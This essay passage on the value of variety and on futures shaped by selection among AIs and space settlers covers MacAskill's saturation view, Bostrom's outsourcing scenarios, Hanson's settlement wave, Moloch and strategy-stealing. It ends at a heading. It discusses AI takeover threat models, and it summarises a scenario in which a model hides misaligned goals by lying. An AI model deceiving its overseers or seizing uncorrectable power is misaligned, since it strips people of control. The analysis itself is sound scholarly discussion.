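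Few moral theories avoid this result. Suppose a world has three different people whose lives score 100, 99 and 98. Raising them all to 100 makes two people better off and nobody worse off, which is an improvement under the Pareto principle. Replacing them with three identical people, also at 100, makes the world no worse under the anonymity principle, which treats worlds with the same welfare scores as equally good. The world of three copies is therefore better than the original one. Theories based on average welfare satisfy both principles, and egalitarian theories provide an extra reason to prefer the copies, who are perfectly equal.

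MacAskill finds the conclusion hard to accept. He imagines a moment of love or insight so wonderful that people would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. If the same resources could produce a very slightly better moment, the universe would consist of endless repetitions of that one, and the first would never happen. He also thinks that most people who could live immensely long lives would choose a range of wonderful experiences over the single best one on repeat, even if they could never feel bored. Likewise, the original statue of David seems to add more to the world than its thousandth replica.

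Someone who adds up welfare can explain part of this reaction away. Variety has usually been useful, because people who live differently make different discoveries. It is also a sensible hedge for anyone who isn't certain what is valuable, since a universe filled with one experience may be filled with the wrong one. MacAskill accepts both points but still prefers Variety when he sets them aside. He reports in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that a number of readers disagree and think Homogeneity really is the best future.

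He offers them a utilitarian argument. Some philosophers hold that an impartial person should judge a world as if they were going to live every life in it, one after another. Anyone who does this and wants variety within a single life has a reason to want it across lives. The argument depends on treating separate people's lives as stages of one life. That idea has a long history in utilitarian thought, but many critics regard it as the theory's central mistake.

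### Does a second copy add anything?

One response is that a universe of identical bliss contains far less than it seems to. If two minds have exactly the same experience, perhaps there is only one experience, occurring in two places. A trillion copies of a blissful hour would then be worth one blissful hour. MacAskill notes that Bostrom argued against this idea in his 2006 paper *Quantity of Experience*.

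The idea has some odd consequences. If the universe is large enough to contain every possible experience, nobody could make it better or worse, since any pain they caused or prevented would already exist elsewhere. The idea also wouldn't lead to the kind of variety people want. MacAskill points out that changing the shade of one background object would create a new experience with essentially the full value of the first. The best future would then be an enormous number of nearly identical lives, like the paperclips with different serial numbers.

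There are good reasons to count each copy as a separate experience. Someone repelled by a universe of identical minds can agree that it contains a trillion happy minds and still doubt that the last one adds as much value as the first.

Repetition may also reduce the welfare of the people themselves. A reader of MacAskill's reply suggests that relationships may be part of a good life, and that they may be worth less when the other person is a copy of oneself. In that case, the best future could not consist of copies of one person. It might still consist of copies of a whole community or of an improved Earth, but the reader finds this much less troubling.

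### Lighting up a map

MacAskill proposes that near-duplicate experiences add less and less value. He pictures a map of all possible kinds of experience, with similar kinds close together. Each happy experience lights up its spot and the area around it. The brighter a spot already is, the less another experience brightens it, and there is a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness of this map minus that of a corresponding map for bad experiences.

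He illustrates this with a toy map of nine squares in a three-by-three grid. The outer squares stand for kinds of experience that matter a good deal, and the centre for experiences that are barely good or barely bad. The welfare of an experience in an outer square is divided equally among that square and the squares that touch it, including diagonally. A square that receives an amount x of welfare has brightness

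φ(x) = x / (x + 1)

Suppose 24 units of welfare all come from one kind of experience, in a corner square. That square touches three others, so four squares receive 6 units each and have a brightness of 6/7 each. If the welfare is instead split equally between two opposite corners, six squares receive 3 units each and have a brightness of 3/4 each, while the centre receives 3 units from each corner.

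| World | Total welfare | Value on the toy map |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of experience | 24 | 3.4 |
| Two very different kinds | 24 | 5.4 |
| Two very different kinds, each less good | 20 | 5.1 |
| Any number of copies of the first kind | No limit | Always below 4 |

On this view, two kinds of experience are better than one even when total welfare is lower, and no number of copies of the one kind can compensate for the missing variety. Tiny changes of detail do not help either, because nearly identical experiences count as almost the same. The view is therefore a better remedy for repetition than a fixed bonus for each distinct pattern.

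The toy map exaggerates how quickly copies lose value. In the version MacAskill favours, a second copy of a blissful experience adds almost as much as the first, and the loss becomes large only with an astronomical number of copies. Each kind of experience also lights up only a tiny part of the map. For any population that has existed so far, the theory would give roughly the same answers as adding up welfare.

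The theory has advantages elsewhere in population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different people in them. If one adds up welfare, enough lives that are barely worth living are better than any given number of excellent ones. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. On the toy map, barely good experiences light up only the centre square, so however many there are, they are worth less than 1 out of a possible 9. The limit on value also prevents tiny chances of enormous rewards from dominating every decision. A guaranteed value of 5 is better than a one in a hundred chance of anything, which is worth at most 0.09.

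Some of these advantages come from how MacAskill draws the map. He acknowledges choosing its distances and areas partly to give acceptable answers, and he has no independent measure of how similar two experiences are. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises this doubt and calls a fixed map of experiences an ambitious project. Fitting a theory to firm moral judgements is normal practice in ethics, but the theory then cannot give much independent support to the judgement that variety matters.

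### Who benefits from variety?

Thornley objects that turning Homogeneity into Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety, art or the natural world apart from its effect on welfare has already accepted this. A person who chooses a varied life also gives up the best possible experience at many moments, and their later selves have no good grounds to complain.

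*The reified referent* develops Thornley's objection. Each person in the varied world lives only one life, so possibly nobody experiences the variety. On this account, calling the pattern valuable means imagining an observer who sees and enjoys the whole, when no such observer exists. This is a strong reply to anyone who believes that only experiences matter, but it has less force against someone who thinks that the extinction of a species is bad even if nobody notices.

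Suffering is a harder problem for the theory. If each addition of the same happiness adds less value than the last, it seems that each addition of the same suffering should matter less too. Suppose the toy world already contains 396 units of one kind of torment in a corner. Multiplying this by ten lowers the world's value by only 0.036. Adding 0.04 units of a new kind of pleasure in an unlit corner raises it by slightly more, so under the theory, doing both improves the world. A critic in Forethought's newsletter gives the example of sending people to eternal torment so that one person can eat an M&M.

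MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view. He could let suffering add up without limit and apply diminishing returns only to happiness. But then enough mild suffering would outweigh any amount of bliss, and tiny risks of vast suffering would dominate every decision. He suggests setting the limit on badness so high that additional suffering counts for little only in worlds with astronomical numbers of near-copies, which makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it.

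The same critic adds that in an infinite universe every kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times, so the map would be fully lit and nothing anyone did would matter. Treating duplicates as a single experience leads to a similar problem. MacAskill's preferred answer uses a number system with infinitely small quantities, in which one more happy life still improves a fully lit map by an infinitely small amount. The theory can then rank the options, though very little is at stake between them.

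These are serious difficulties for one particular theory. Someone could reject that theory and still think that a universe of identical bliss is missing something. The case for variety seems to rest mainly on that reaction and on the comparison with a single life. Both are reasonable evidence, but they are unlikely to persuade someone who shares neither intuition. Yudkowsky's argument also requires the identical universe to be worthless, which is much harder to believe than that it falls short of the best. If each of its minds is happier than any human has ever been, it has very little in common with a universe of paperclips except monotony.

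MacAskill sees a link between variety and fragile value. If his theory is roughly right, even a future full of joyful and very different lives could fall far short of the best one, for example if those lives were all recognisably human and included no kinds of mind that humans would never have imagined. People who kept tight control of the future to protect their own values might lose most of the value that was possible. His theory therefore counts against a universe designed entirely to human taste, as well as against indifferent AIs.

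The future could be monotonous even if everyone in it wanted variety. MacAskill imagines many future beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible and all discover the same best life. Each has a reason to choose it, but together they create a world far more uniform than any of them would like. He compares variety to a public good, such as clean air, which people may fail to provide when each acts alone. Groups could agree to live in different ways, but each would have to give up a little welfare and trust the others to do the same.

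## Replicators: futures shaped by selection

If people each choose the best life for themselves, the world may become more uniform than any of them wanted. Selection can go further and produce a world that nobody chose. If some agents copy themselves faster than others, and the copies inherit whatever made them faster, the faster kinds become common. This can happen without anyone giving an AI a bad goal or any single agent taking control.

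Even a small advantage in growth rate can let one type of AI almost entirely displace another if it lasts. Suppose two types start in equal numbers and one grows 1 per cent faster in each period. After n periods it outnumbers the other by 1.01ⁿ to 1, which is 1.1 to 1 after ten periods, 2.7 to 1 after a hundred, and about 21,000 to 1 after a thousand. If the two types share a fixed supply of a million computers, the slower type would then run on about 48 of them. For software that copies itself daily, a thousand periods is less than three years.

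The same type also has to keep the advantage. If a coin toss decided which type grew 1 per cent faster in each period, the ratio after a thousand periods would very probably be less than 2 to 1.

### Outsourcing the mind

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways selection could remove everything people care about while technology and wealth kept growing. He questions what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution's good record is a reason to expect more progress. Even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, people would still be on one of the others and see a long record of success.

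In the first scenario, which Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, people upload their minds by running detailed copies of their brains as software. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload no longer needs to know arithmetic, because it can buy time on an arithmetic module. It can also hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and later an executive module to run its personal life. Some uploads enjoy thinking for themselves, but they are less efficient and over time lose ground to those that outsource everything. The resulting economy could be richer and more complex than anything today and contain no conscious beings.

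This depends on whether modules work well only with others that developed alongside them, a technical question that nobody can answer yet. If they do, minds roughly like human ones would remain the most efficient. Bostrom allows for this but sees no reason to be confident of it, since the human design may be best only for minds made of neurons.

In his other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery, such as improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. People enjoy jokes, friendship and dancing because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and have children, but the same tastes might only slow software down.

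Art might survive as a display that only the fit can sustain, like the peacock's tail, but Bostrom has three doubts. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they would copy themselves. Displays would also be unnecessary if an auditor could inspect an upload directly, much as banks already prefer financial statements to expensive watches as evidence of wealth. And any displays that did survive might not be beautiful, since nature produces the toad's croak as well as the nightingale's song.

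Bostrom thinks people have escaped such pressures so far partly because humans reproduce slowly and few want as many children as possible. Economies have therefore grown faster than populations, and incomes have risen. But uploads could double in number in days, and even settling space would not provide enough resources for them all. A civilisation that expanded in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed. Between its tenth and hundredth years, that rate would grow a hundredfold, while a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10²⁷.

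A type that is outcompeted may die out, or it may keep growing while its share of the total shrinks. If two types start out equally numerous and grow by 1 per cent and 2.01 per cent per period, then after a thousand periods the slower type is 21,000 times as numerous as it was, but its share has fallen from a half to about one in 21,000. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the faster type has used up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. The lost opportunity is certainly great, but a future with 21,000 times as many happy beings as before is very different from an empty one.

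Bostrom argues only that such a future is possible. He says that he is not making a forecast, and that there is no strong reason to think selection will or won't favour these outcomes.

### A fire at the frontier

Selection might be especially strong among settlers spreading through space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of settlement in which probes land at oases such as stars, build up resources there, and launch more probes. He assumes that settlers' values vary, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star. If the process lasts long enough, the settlers at the front will be those who travel at the highest speed anyone can sustain, whatever the other settlers prefer.

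More precisely, colonies at the front behave as if they were choosing the distance x and the time T between one generation and the next to make x/T as large as possible, subject to

G(x, T) ≥ 1

where G is the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. Suppose that every journey covers 10 light-years and takes 20 years. A colony that first grows for 40 years founds one successor on average, and this number doubles with every further ten years of growth.

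| Years of growth before launch | Successors per colony | Speed of advance (light-years per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 80 | 16 | 0.10 |

The colonies that wait longer leave far more successors per generation, but those that launch after 40 years make up the front. If a colony there would leave two successors on average, it could launch slightly earlier, still replace itself, and get ahead. So in Hanson's model, however many seeds a colony at the front launches, an average of only one survives to found another colony.

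This makes toughness extremely valuable. If one plain seed in a trillion survives the crossing, doubling the distance seeds can penetrate through dust and radiation raises the survival rate to one in a million, and doubling that distance again raises it to one in a thousand.

Settlers selected in this way would have little interest in staying anywhere to build a lasting civilisation. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks. This differs from tiling because the wave would pass over any resource that took a long time to exploit, and slower settlers could use what was left. Hanson calculates that a later wave from the same starting point, moving at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would reach less than half of its volume, because volume depends on the cube of distance. That could still be a vast region. In an email discussion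 in April 1998, someone suggested to him that mutations among the pioneers would produce squatters, who would settle behind the front. Hanson found this plausible but had not modelled it. The space behind the front might therefore be varied even if the front was monotonous.

Settlers could try to agree on rules, but in an email that March, Hanson argued that the rules would be hard to enforce. Any rule that had an effect would slow the wave down, so someone who broke it could get ahead, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) writes that the mix of settlers, from greedy to careful, depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

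Selection also has more effect over more generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make short journeys and so go through many generations, whereas settlers who launched probes over very long distances would need only a few. Crossing 10 billion light-years in hops of 10 million takes a thousand generations, over which a 1 per cent advantage per generation grows to a ratio of 21,000 to 1. In hops of a billion light-years, the crossing takes ten generations and the ratio reaches only 1.1 to 1, so the final mixture of settlers would be much like the initial one.

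### Rats that stopped making art

Imagine a few rats on an island with plenty of food. They spend their spare time composing music and poetry. They multiply until the island can't feed them all, and some of each generation starves. One group gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and it loses fewer of its young. After enough generations no rat makes art, although every one of them might have preferred the old life.

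Scott Alexander used cases like this to describe a general trap, which he named after Moloch, a god whose worshippers sacrificed their children in return for victory. Wherever agents compete hard enough, those who sacrifice something they value for an advantage will prosper, and the rest must copy them or disappear. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody has an advantage and the thing they valued is gone. He finds the same pattern in arms races, cancer, and firms that would like to pay workers more but would go bankrupt if they did.

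Alexander also asks why life is as pleasant as it is, and he finds four brakes on the process:

- **Spare resources.** Recent economic growth has given people room for pursuits that do not help them to compete.
- **Physical limits.** An employer who never let anyone sleep would get less work done.
- **The need to please people.** A coffee plantation has to produce coffee that customers like and offer wages that workers accept.
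- **Agreements.** Laws, customs and treaties can punish those who gain an advantage by harming everyone else.

Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three. Software that can copy itself at will uses up spare resources, and machines do not need sleep. A coffee plantation would have less reason to please its customers if it could use a pesticide that poisons them without their noticing, and less reason to please its workers if it could buy robots to pick the coffee. That leaves agreements, and he doubts that human institutions are strong enough to enforce them. He hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and can end the competition.

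*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and that niceness can win if people are only 95 per cent selfish. *Moloch and multi-level selection* summarises a rebuttal by Zvi Mowshowitz, who does not think it is luck that the worst outcomes have not happened. He argues that perfect competition does not exist, that the world changes too much for any strategy to stay the best, and that even ruthless companies consist of individuals with human concerns.

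The coin-toss example supports the point about change. The good record so far is weaker evidence, because Alexander agrees that the brakes have worked but fears that they will fail once machines replace workers and customers. The mild generosity of people who are 95 per cent selfish could also shrink if slightly more selfish agents copy themselves faster, unless generosity brings some advantage of its own.

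### Races and locusts

Civilisations can end up racing to expand even if none of them wants to, which is a different problem from facing a rival that enjoys racing. Suppose two civilisations both want galaxies to use later. If both expand slowly, each ends up with 50 units of resources. If both hurry, they burn fuel and end up with 40 each. If only one hurries, it gets 70 and the other gets 20. Each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and each ends up with 10 units less than if both had expanded slowly. An enforceable agreement would solve this, and even a paperclip maximiser would have reason to sign it, because it could turn the unburned fuel into paperclips.

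Some writers call agents "locusts" if they want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, for no further purpose. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. It would not see this as a loss, so it would have no interest in a treaty that saved galaxies.

Selection could produce locusts by small steps, even without a programming mistake. An ordinary agent wants resources as a means to its goals, and sooner or later it diverts some of them from growth to those goals. An agent that came to want growth for its own sake would never do this, so selection favours such agents wherever faster growth wins.

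### Stealing the locusts' strategy

A more hopeful view is that agents with good values can copy their rivals' strategies and gain just as much influence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99 per cent. Suppose the humans form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. The AI then has no edge over any one group, so all hundred competitors can expect equal shares, and humans would keep about 99 per cent. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in certain games has no winning strategy, because the first player could steal it.

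The groups don't have to rely on human workers, who could hardly match advanced AI. Just as a parent can hire a guard to protect a child, people could hire very capable AIs to compete for them, and use the proceeds for things unrelated to competing.

In space, settlers who wanted to create happy lives could behave exactly like locusts until they reached the last accessible galaxies, and only then start building. Their probes would need extra instructions for that final stage, which might take up a billionth of their memory and slow them down by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the settlers would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the locusts, which is less than the effect of ordinary accidents along the way. The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond some billions of light-years out of reach, so the race is too short for this difference to matter. Over a trillion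 trillion light-years, it would leave the settlers a trillion light-years behind.

Locusts could still defeat this plan in two ways. One is by burning what other settlers want to keep. If the fastest way to travel consumes nearly everything in each galaxy, settlers who travel that way have little left at the end, and those who refuse fall behind. Settlers could reasonably burn the early galaxies and save the last ones, since speed no longer helps once there is nowhere left to go. How much this saves depends on the physics of space travel. It also takes a great deal of self-control, which may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

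Locusts could also take galaxies by attacking those who already hold them. If it is much easier to defend a galaxy than to conquer one, the locusts get only the galaxies they reach first. Distance may well favour the defenders, because an attacker has to bring everything with it. If attack is easier, peaceful settlers must keep building weapons, and the locusts will not agree to disarm.

Agents with good values could also be at a disadvantage against rivals that are not locusts. They might refuse to lie, have fragile humans to protect, or stop to think about what they want while others press ahead. They might spend resources making sure their successors share their values. And if the most successful strategy involves great suffering, agents who object to suffering can't copy it without losing part of what they were competing for. A rival with scruples would have similar problems, so the outcome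 depends on which values the competitors hold.

### Taxes, bans and the danger of control

People could try to prevent dangerous types of mind from arising if future competition would destroy what they value. Bostrom thinks advanced software could avoid almost all copying errors, but new types could still arise when minds learned, merged or added abilities. Some people alive today would also gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure, and Bostrom sees no ethical way to remove them from the population.

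He prefers to change which types prosper. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives. In the example of the two types of AI, a tax that cancelled the faster type's 1 per cent advantage would keep their numbers equal for ever. The government could leave most joyless agents alone, since robots without feelings might add more to total wealth than they took from it.

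Bostrom gives three reasons an untaxed market might not be enough. The more productive agents could rob the others or bend the laws in their favour. Happy agents might gradually change their values or have successors who did not share them. And a million people might all want joyful beings to exist in the distant future, yet each might leave it to the others to pay.

A single country that adopted such taxes would grow more slowly than its rivals, and selection would then act on countries instead of individuals. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. It could be a dictatorship, but also a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcing itself. Without a singleton, he suggests, some agents that enjoyed life might join the winning side in a general war over resources in return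 for permanent protection, but this would be a wasteful and risky way to reach much the same result.

Taxes alone would not stop locusts. People would have to ban the creation of agents that value growth for its own sake, and perhaps limit reproduction, space settlement and weapons. Enforcing these rules would require enormous foresight and close surveillance, and people with bad aims could gain control of the enforcement powers. A government that tried to suppress every future rival would resemble Cronus, who in Greek myth swallows his children because of a prophecy that one of them will overthrow him.

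Such a government could itself make the future dull. If it banned experiments for fear of what they might lead to, it could preserve a single culture for billions of years. Bostrom calls such a frozen society undesirable, and he warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. The right amount of control therefore depends on how bad the world would be without it.

### Hawks, doves and plankton

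Some of the harshest competition in nature, however, has not produced uniformity. Very many species of plankton compete for the same light in water that looks much the same everywhere, and no single species has replaced the rest.

Several things prevent it. An organism that spends energy on armour has less for growth, so none can be the best at everything. Each new species also creates openings for others, such as those that eat it. And when a species becomes very common, the others gain more by exploiting its weaknesses. This is an example of what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is.

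The hawk–dove game is a standard illustration. Two animals meet over food worth 2 points. A hawk always fights, while a dove shares with another dove but leaves the food to a hawk. When two hawks meet, one wins the food and the other loses 4 points from injury, so each gets −1 on average.

| | Meeting a hawk | Meeting a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Result for a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Result for a dove | 0 | 1 |

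If a fraction h of the population are hawks, the average results are

hawk: −h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 3h

dove: 1 − h

When 10 per cent are hawks, a hawk averages 1.7 and a dove 0.9, so hawks spread. When 90 per cent are hawks, a hawk averages −0.7 and a dove 0.1, so doves spread. The averages are equal when half are hawks, and the population settles there.

Hawks do worse as they become more common, unlike the type with a steady 1 per cent advantage. But hawks and doves continue to coexist only if injuries are harmful enough. If an injury takes away 20 points, the population settles at 10 per cent hawks. If it takes away only 1 point, hawks do better at every frequency and the doves die out. This could matter for AI, because a program that can restore itself from a backup has less to lose in a fight.

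The game doesn't guarantee different types of animal either. A population of identical animals that each toss a coin to decide whether to fight gives the same average results. Members of the mixed population also do worse than they would in a population of doves, averaging half a point each instead of one.

In other contests, no type is best overall. A shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the most common type could keep changing indefinitely.

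Which pattern an AI economy or a wave of settlement would follow depends on features like these:

| | One type takes over | Several types survive |
|---|---|---|
| The advantage | Stays the same however common the type is | Shrinks as the type becomes common |
| AI economy | One design is the best at most tasks, and anyone can copy it cheaply | Different tasks need different designs, and scarce skills earn more |
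| Conflict | Losers recover cheaply from backups | Fighting is costly, or allies combine against whoever is strongest |
| Space settlement | Many short hops, with nobody able to protect a claim | Few long hops, with claims that are cheap to defend |

An AI economy would have some features from each column. Copying a model costs far less than training one, which helps a single design to spread. But if every company used the same design, they would all share its weaknesses, and a rival or a criminal would profit from finding them. In space, long journeys could preserve several types even without frequency-dependent selection, because too few generations would pass for one type to win.

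### Values that came from competition

Defenders of competition can also point to human values, which evolved among creatures that had to compete. A group whose members help each other can beat a larger number of individuals who don't. Affection helps people form such groups, anger makes them punish cheats, and curiosity leads them to useful discoveries. Other animals have similar drives, so evolution may commonly produce them. On this view, Alexander gives spare resources too much credit for what people value, because a species under relaxed selection mostly accumulates defects rather than developing pursuits such as poetry.

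Competition rewards cooperation only in certain circumstances. Suppose two agents each get 3 points from a deal if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while an agent that cheats an honest partner gets 5. The partner starts out honest, but once cheated it cheats in every later deal. If there is a 90 per cent chance of another deal after each one, an agent that is always honest can expect a total of 30 points, and one that always cheats can expect 14. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the totals are 3.75 and 5.25. With these scores, honesty earns more than cheating when the chance of another deal is above one half.

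AIs would meet some of the conditions for this better than people do, and others worse.

| Condition | Why it supports cooperation | How AIs might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar power | The weak can combine against a bully | One AI might be stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides do better by dealing than by fighting | AIs that each want only one thing may have little to offer each other |
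| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | An AI could merge with others or change its identity, leaving nobody to hold responsible |
| Limited computation | Simple rules such as "don't steal" are cheaper than working out every case | An AI might calculate exactly when stealing would pay |

Cooperation could remain useful even to an AI stronger than any single rival, because it might still be much weaker than all of them combined. AIs might also cooperate far better than people, since they could exchange thoughts directly and inspect each other's code, which might make cheating impossible. But a society in which nobody could cheat would have little use for honesty, loyalty or forgiveness, so selection might not preserve them.

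Very close cooperation might also reduce variety. A pharaoh who wanted to conquer more land had to send a general, who might rebel. An AI could send a copy of itself, and groups of AIs might merge into enormous minds. Distance would limit how closely they could cooperate. A signal takes minutes to cross a structure built around a star and years to reach the nearest other star, so the parts of a mind spread over several stars could barely consult one another. They would have to act separately and might come to want different things.

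The reply refutes the claim that hard competition always destroys everything except the will to compete. It is much weaker evidence that competition usually produces good values. It relies mostly on one species, and people could ask the question only because their lineage had produced minds like theirs. Cooperation has also worked best between those who could help or harm each other. Humans with nothing to offer a society of AIs would be in a weak position, and the AIs could treat each other with great consideration while ignoring them.

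### Many forms, and somebody to enjoy them

In a world shaped by selection, variety and value need not occur together. The economy of the Mindless Outsourcers could contain more kinds of agent than there are species of beetle, each adapted to its own trade, with nobody there to benefit. All-Work-And-No-Fun has conscious workers whose welfare matters, but it has very little variety because their days are all alike.

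A world of locusts could be varied, because to keep winning, locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and respond to each other's inventions. They might form something like an ecosystem, with predators, parasites and changing strategies. Variety alone would not make such a world worth having. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, a world of very clever locusts would be full of conscious beings. But they might suffer, as many wild animals do in rich ecosystems, or be constantly at war.

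The hawk–dove calculation gives the same answer whether hawks and doves have feelings or are lines of code. A trait survives selection if it helps its owner to spread, or if it is a by-product of another trait that does. Curiosity might survive among AIs that needed to make discoveries, but enjoyment of jokes might survive only if minds without a sense of humour turned out to do worse work.

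## The range of outcomes

Competition among many AIs and rule by a single maximiser are only two of the possible futures. Most of the futures people discuss differ on five questions. Does one agent make the most important decisions, or do many? Do those agents want one simple thing or several? Can they get enough of what they want? Do people keep any control? If there are many AIs, did they all come from the same training and end up with the same character?

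Yes-or-no answers would give 32 combinations. The five futures below show how differently the answers can combine.

| Future | Who decides | What they want | Can they get enough? | Do people keep control? | Do the AIs share an origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip universe | One AI | One simple thing | No | No | There is only one |
| Trading powers | Several AIs and human governments | Many things | Mostly | Yes, over part of the world | No |
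| Copied workforce | Millions of copies of one AI | Many things, but all want the same ones | Partly | Very little | Yes |
| Runaway economy | Firms, states and AIs, with nobody in charge | Profit, security and growth | No | Less every year | Some do |
| Protected diversity | One authority | That many societies can live as they choose | Mostly | Yes, within its rules | It matters little |

The single-objective case, in the first row, requires four conditions. One AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, must gain so much power that nobody can stop it. Its final goals must come down to one simple thing, or one of them must outweigh the rest when resources are plentiful. It must never get enough of that thing, and people must lose the ability to correct it. If any of these conditions fails, the future could look quite different. For example, a single AI with a goal it could fully satisfy might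 leave most of the universe untouched, and two maximisers with different goals might divide the universe between them.

A future can be likely even if it is only one of many possible outcomes. If each of the four conditions had a 50 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 6 per cent. If each had a 90 per cent chance, it would be about 66 per cent. The conditions also affect each other, since an AI that can never get enough has more reason to seize power than one that is almost satisfied.

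Control is a matter of degree. Vinding notes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that an elected government is mostly in power in its own country, while even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. An AI could likewise dominate the world and still leave many decisions to others. It also matters which people keep control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. If a handful of people took over in this way, the variety of the future would depend on what they allowed.

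Suppose that four AIs each have a 10 per cent chance of having goals that threaten people. If the chances are independent, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one AI is dangerous and a one in 10,000 chance that all four are. If the four are copies of one model, both chances are 10 per cent. Using copies makes it less likely that any AI is dangerous, but if one is, there is no safe AI to help contain it. Real systems probably fall between these extremes. Networks that learn from similar data often represent the world in similar ways. But an OpenAI employee who writes as roon says that repeating a training run with different random numbers gives a model a slightly different personality.

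### Lists and rough probabilities

Several writers have tried to list the main possibilities. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes one world in which AI progress fizzles out and two in which civilisation continues in a recognisable form, with life getting better in one and worse in the other. In the remaining two, AI transforms everything, and people either live in a utopia or die out. The AIs in the utopia act like benevolent gods, though Aaronson and Barak joke that they might decide humans need some conflict and put everyone in a simulation of 2020s Twitter.

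The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve scenarios in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In one, an AI keeps some humans alive like animals in a zoo. In another, an AI intervenes only to stop anyone from building a second superintelligence. In a third, people accept AIs as worthy descendants and die out gracefully, and in a fourth, they give up advanced technology.

As with lists of possible goals, the number of outcomes listed doesn't show how probable they are. Aaronson and Barak use one name, Paperclipalypse, for any future in which AI wipes people out, whatever it does afterwards, but someone could just as well divide that outcome into fifty kinds of lifeless universe.

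*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, follows a single chain of events in much more detail. An American company's model learns to improve itself, while China stays a few months behind. The model's output becomes almost impossible for people to understand, and they eventually discover that the model has the wrong goals and has been lying about them. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether the United States gives up some speed for safety. The scenario shows how a few decisions could matter enormously, but its two endings cover very little of the range of outcomes.

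Nate Soares, with his colleague Rob Bensinger, sorted possible futures into classes by how good they would be. He then estimated how likely each class would be if humans never built superintelligence, a scenario he does not consider plausible. His odds convert to the following percentages.

| Class | Meaning | Chance if humans never build superintelligence | Chance if, in addition, nobody from elsewhere overpowers them |
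|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 3% | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations | 15% | 68% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 21% | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | No worse than an empty universe, with much conscious experience | 15% | 7% |
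| Unconscious Meh | No worse than an empty universe, with little or no conscious experience | 42% | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 3% | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The two columns differ so much because Soares thinks humans without superintelligence would probably lose to someone who had it. He gives a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens would overpower them and a 30 per cent chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would. Nearly all of the 42 per cent for unconscious futures comes from those two cases.

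Soares is far more pessimistic about a misaligned AI built on Earth, and expects it to leave a wasteland of molecular squiggles. He is about 90 per cent confident that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than 1 per cent of them would be conscious. He has more hope for evolved aliens, because a process like the one that shaped humans would have shaped them. He guesses that more of them would create something strange and admirable than something worthless. He describes all these estimates as rough and unstable.

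The classes rank futures by their worth, so very different futures can fall into the same class. A galaxy of squiggles and Soares's galaxy of endlessly varied puppet shows would both count as Unconscious Meh. A forecast that most misaligned AIs would produce futures in that class is therefore compatible with those futures differing widely from one another.

One reader stopped filling in the probabilities because it was unclear whose idea of value to use. Another commenter replied that people should use their own, and predicted that one person's values, given enough knowledge and reflection, would lead to the same answers as everyone's. The complaint seems justified, since the exercise combines a forecast of events with a moral judgement about them, so two people who expected the same future could put it in different classes.

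A writer on LessWrong estimates the chances that misaligned AI successors would have each of six features: being conscious (80 per cent), existing as separate minds (90), caring about each other (99), getting bored (90), avoiding merely stimulating their own reward systems (80) and continuing to learn (90). Multiplying these gives a 46 per cent chance of all six, which he lowers to about a third because the list is incomplete. Multiplying the chances that each feature is absent gives a one in 2.5 million chance of a future with none of them.

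Commenters objected that the features are not independent. If there were even a 1 per cent chance of a design that lacked all six, the author's figure for ending up with none would be too low by a factor of at least 25,000. A reader also noted that a self-aware, cooperative AI that kept learning could still want only paperclips. The 54 per cent chance that at least one feature is missing is also a worry for anyone who thinks a future needs all six to be worth much. The author advises people to take the numbers seriously but not literally, and has elsewhere put the chance of a paperclip universe below 1 per cent.

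### When an AI would rather trade

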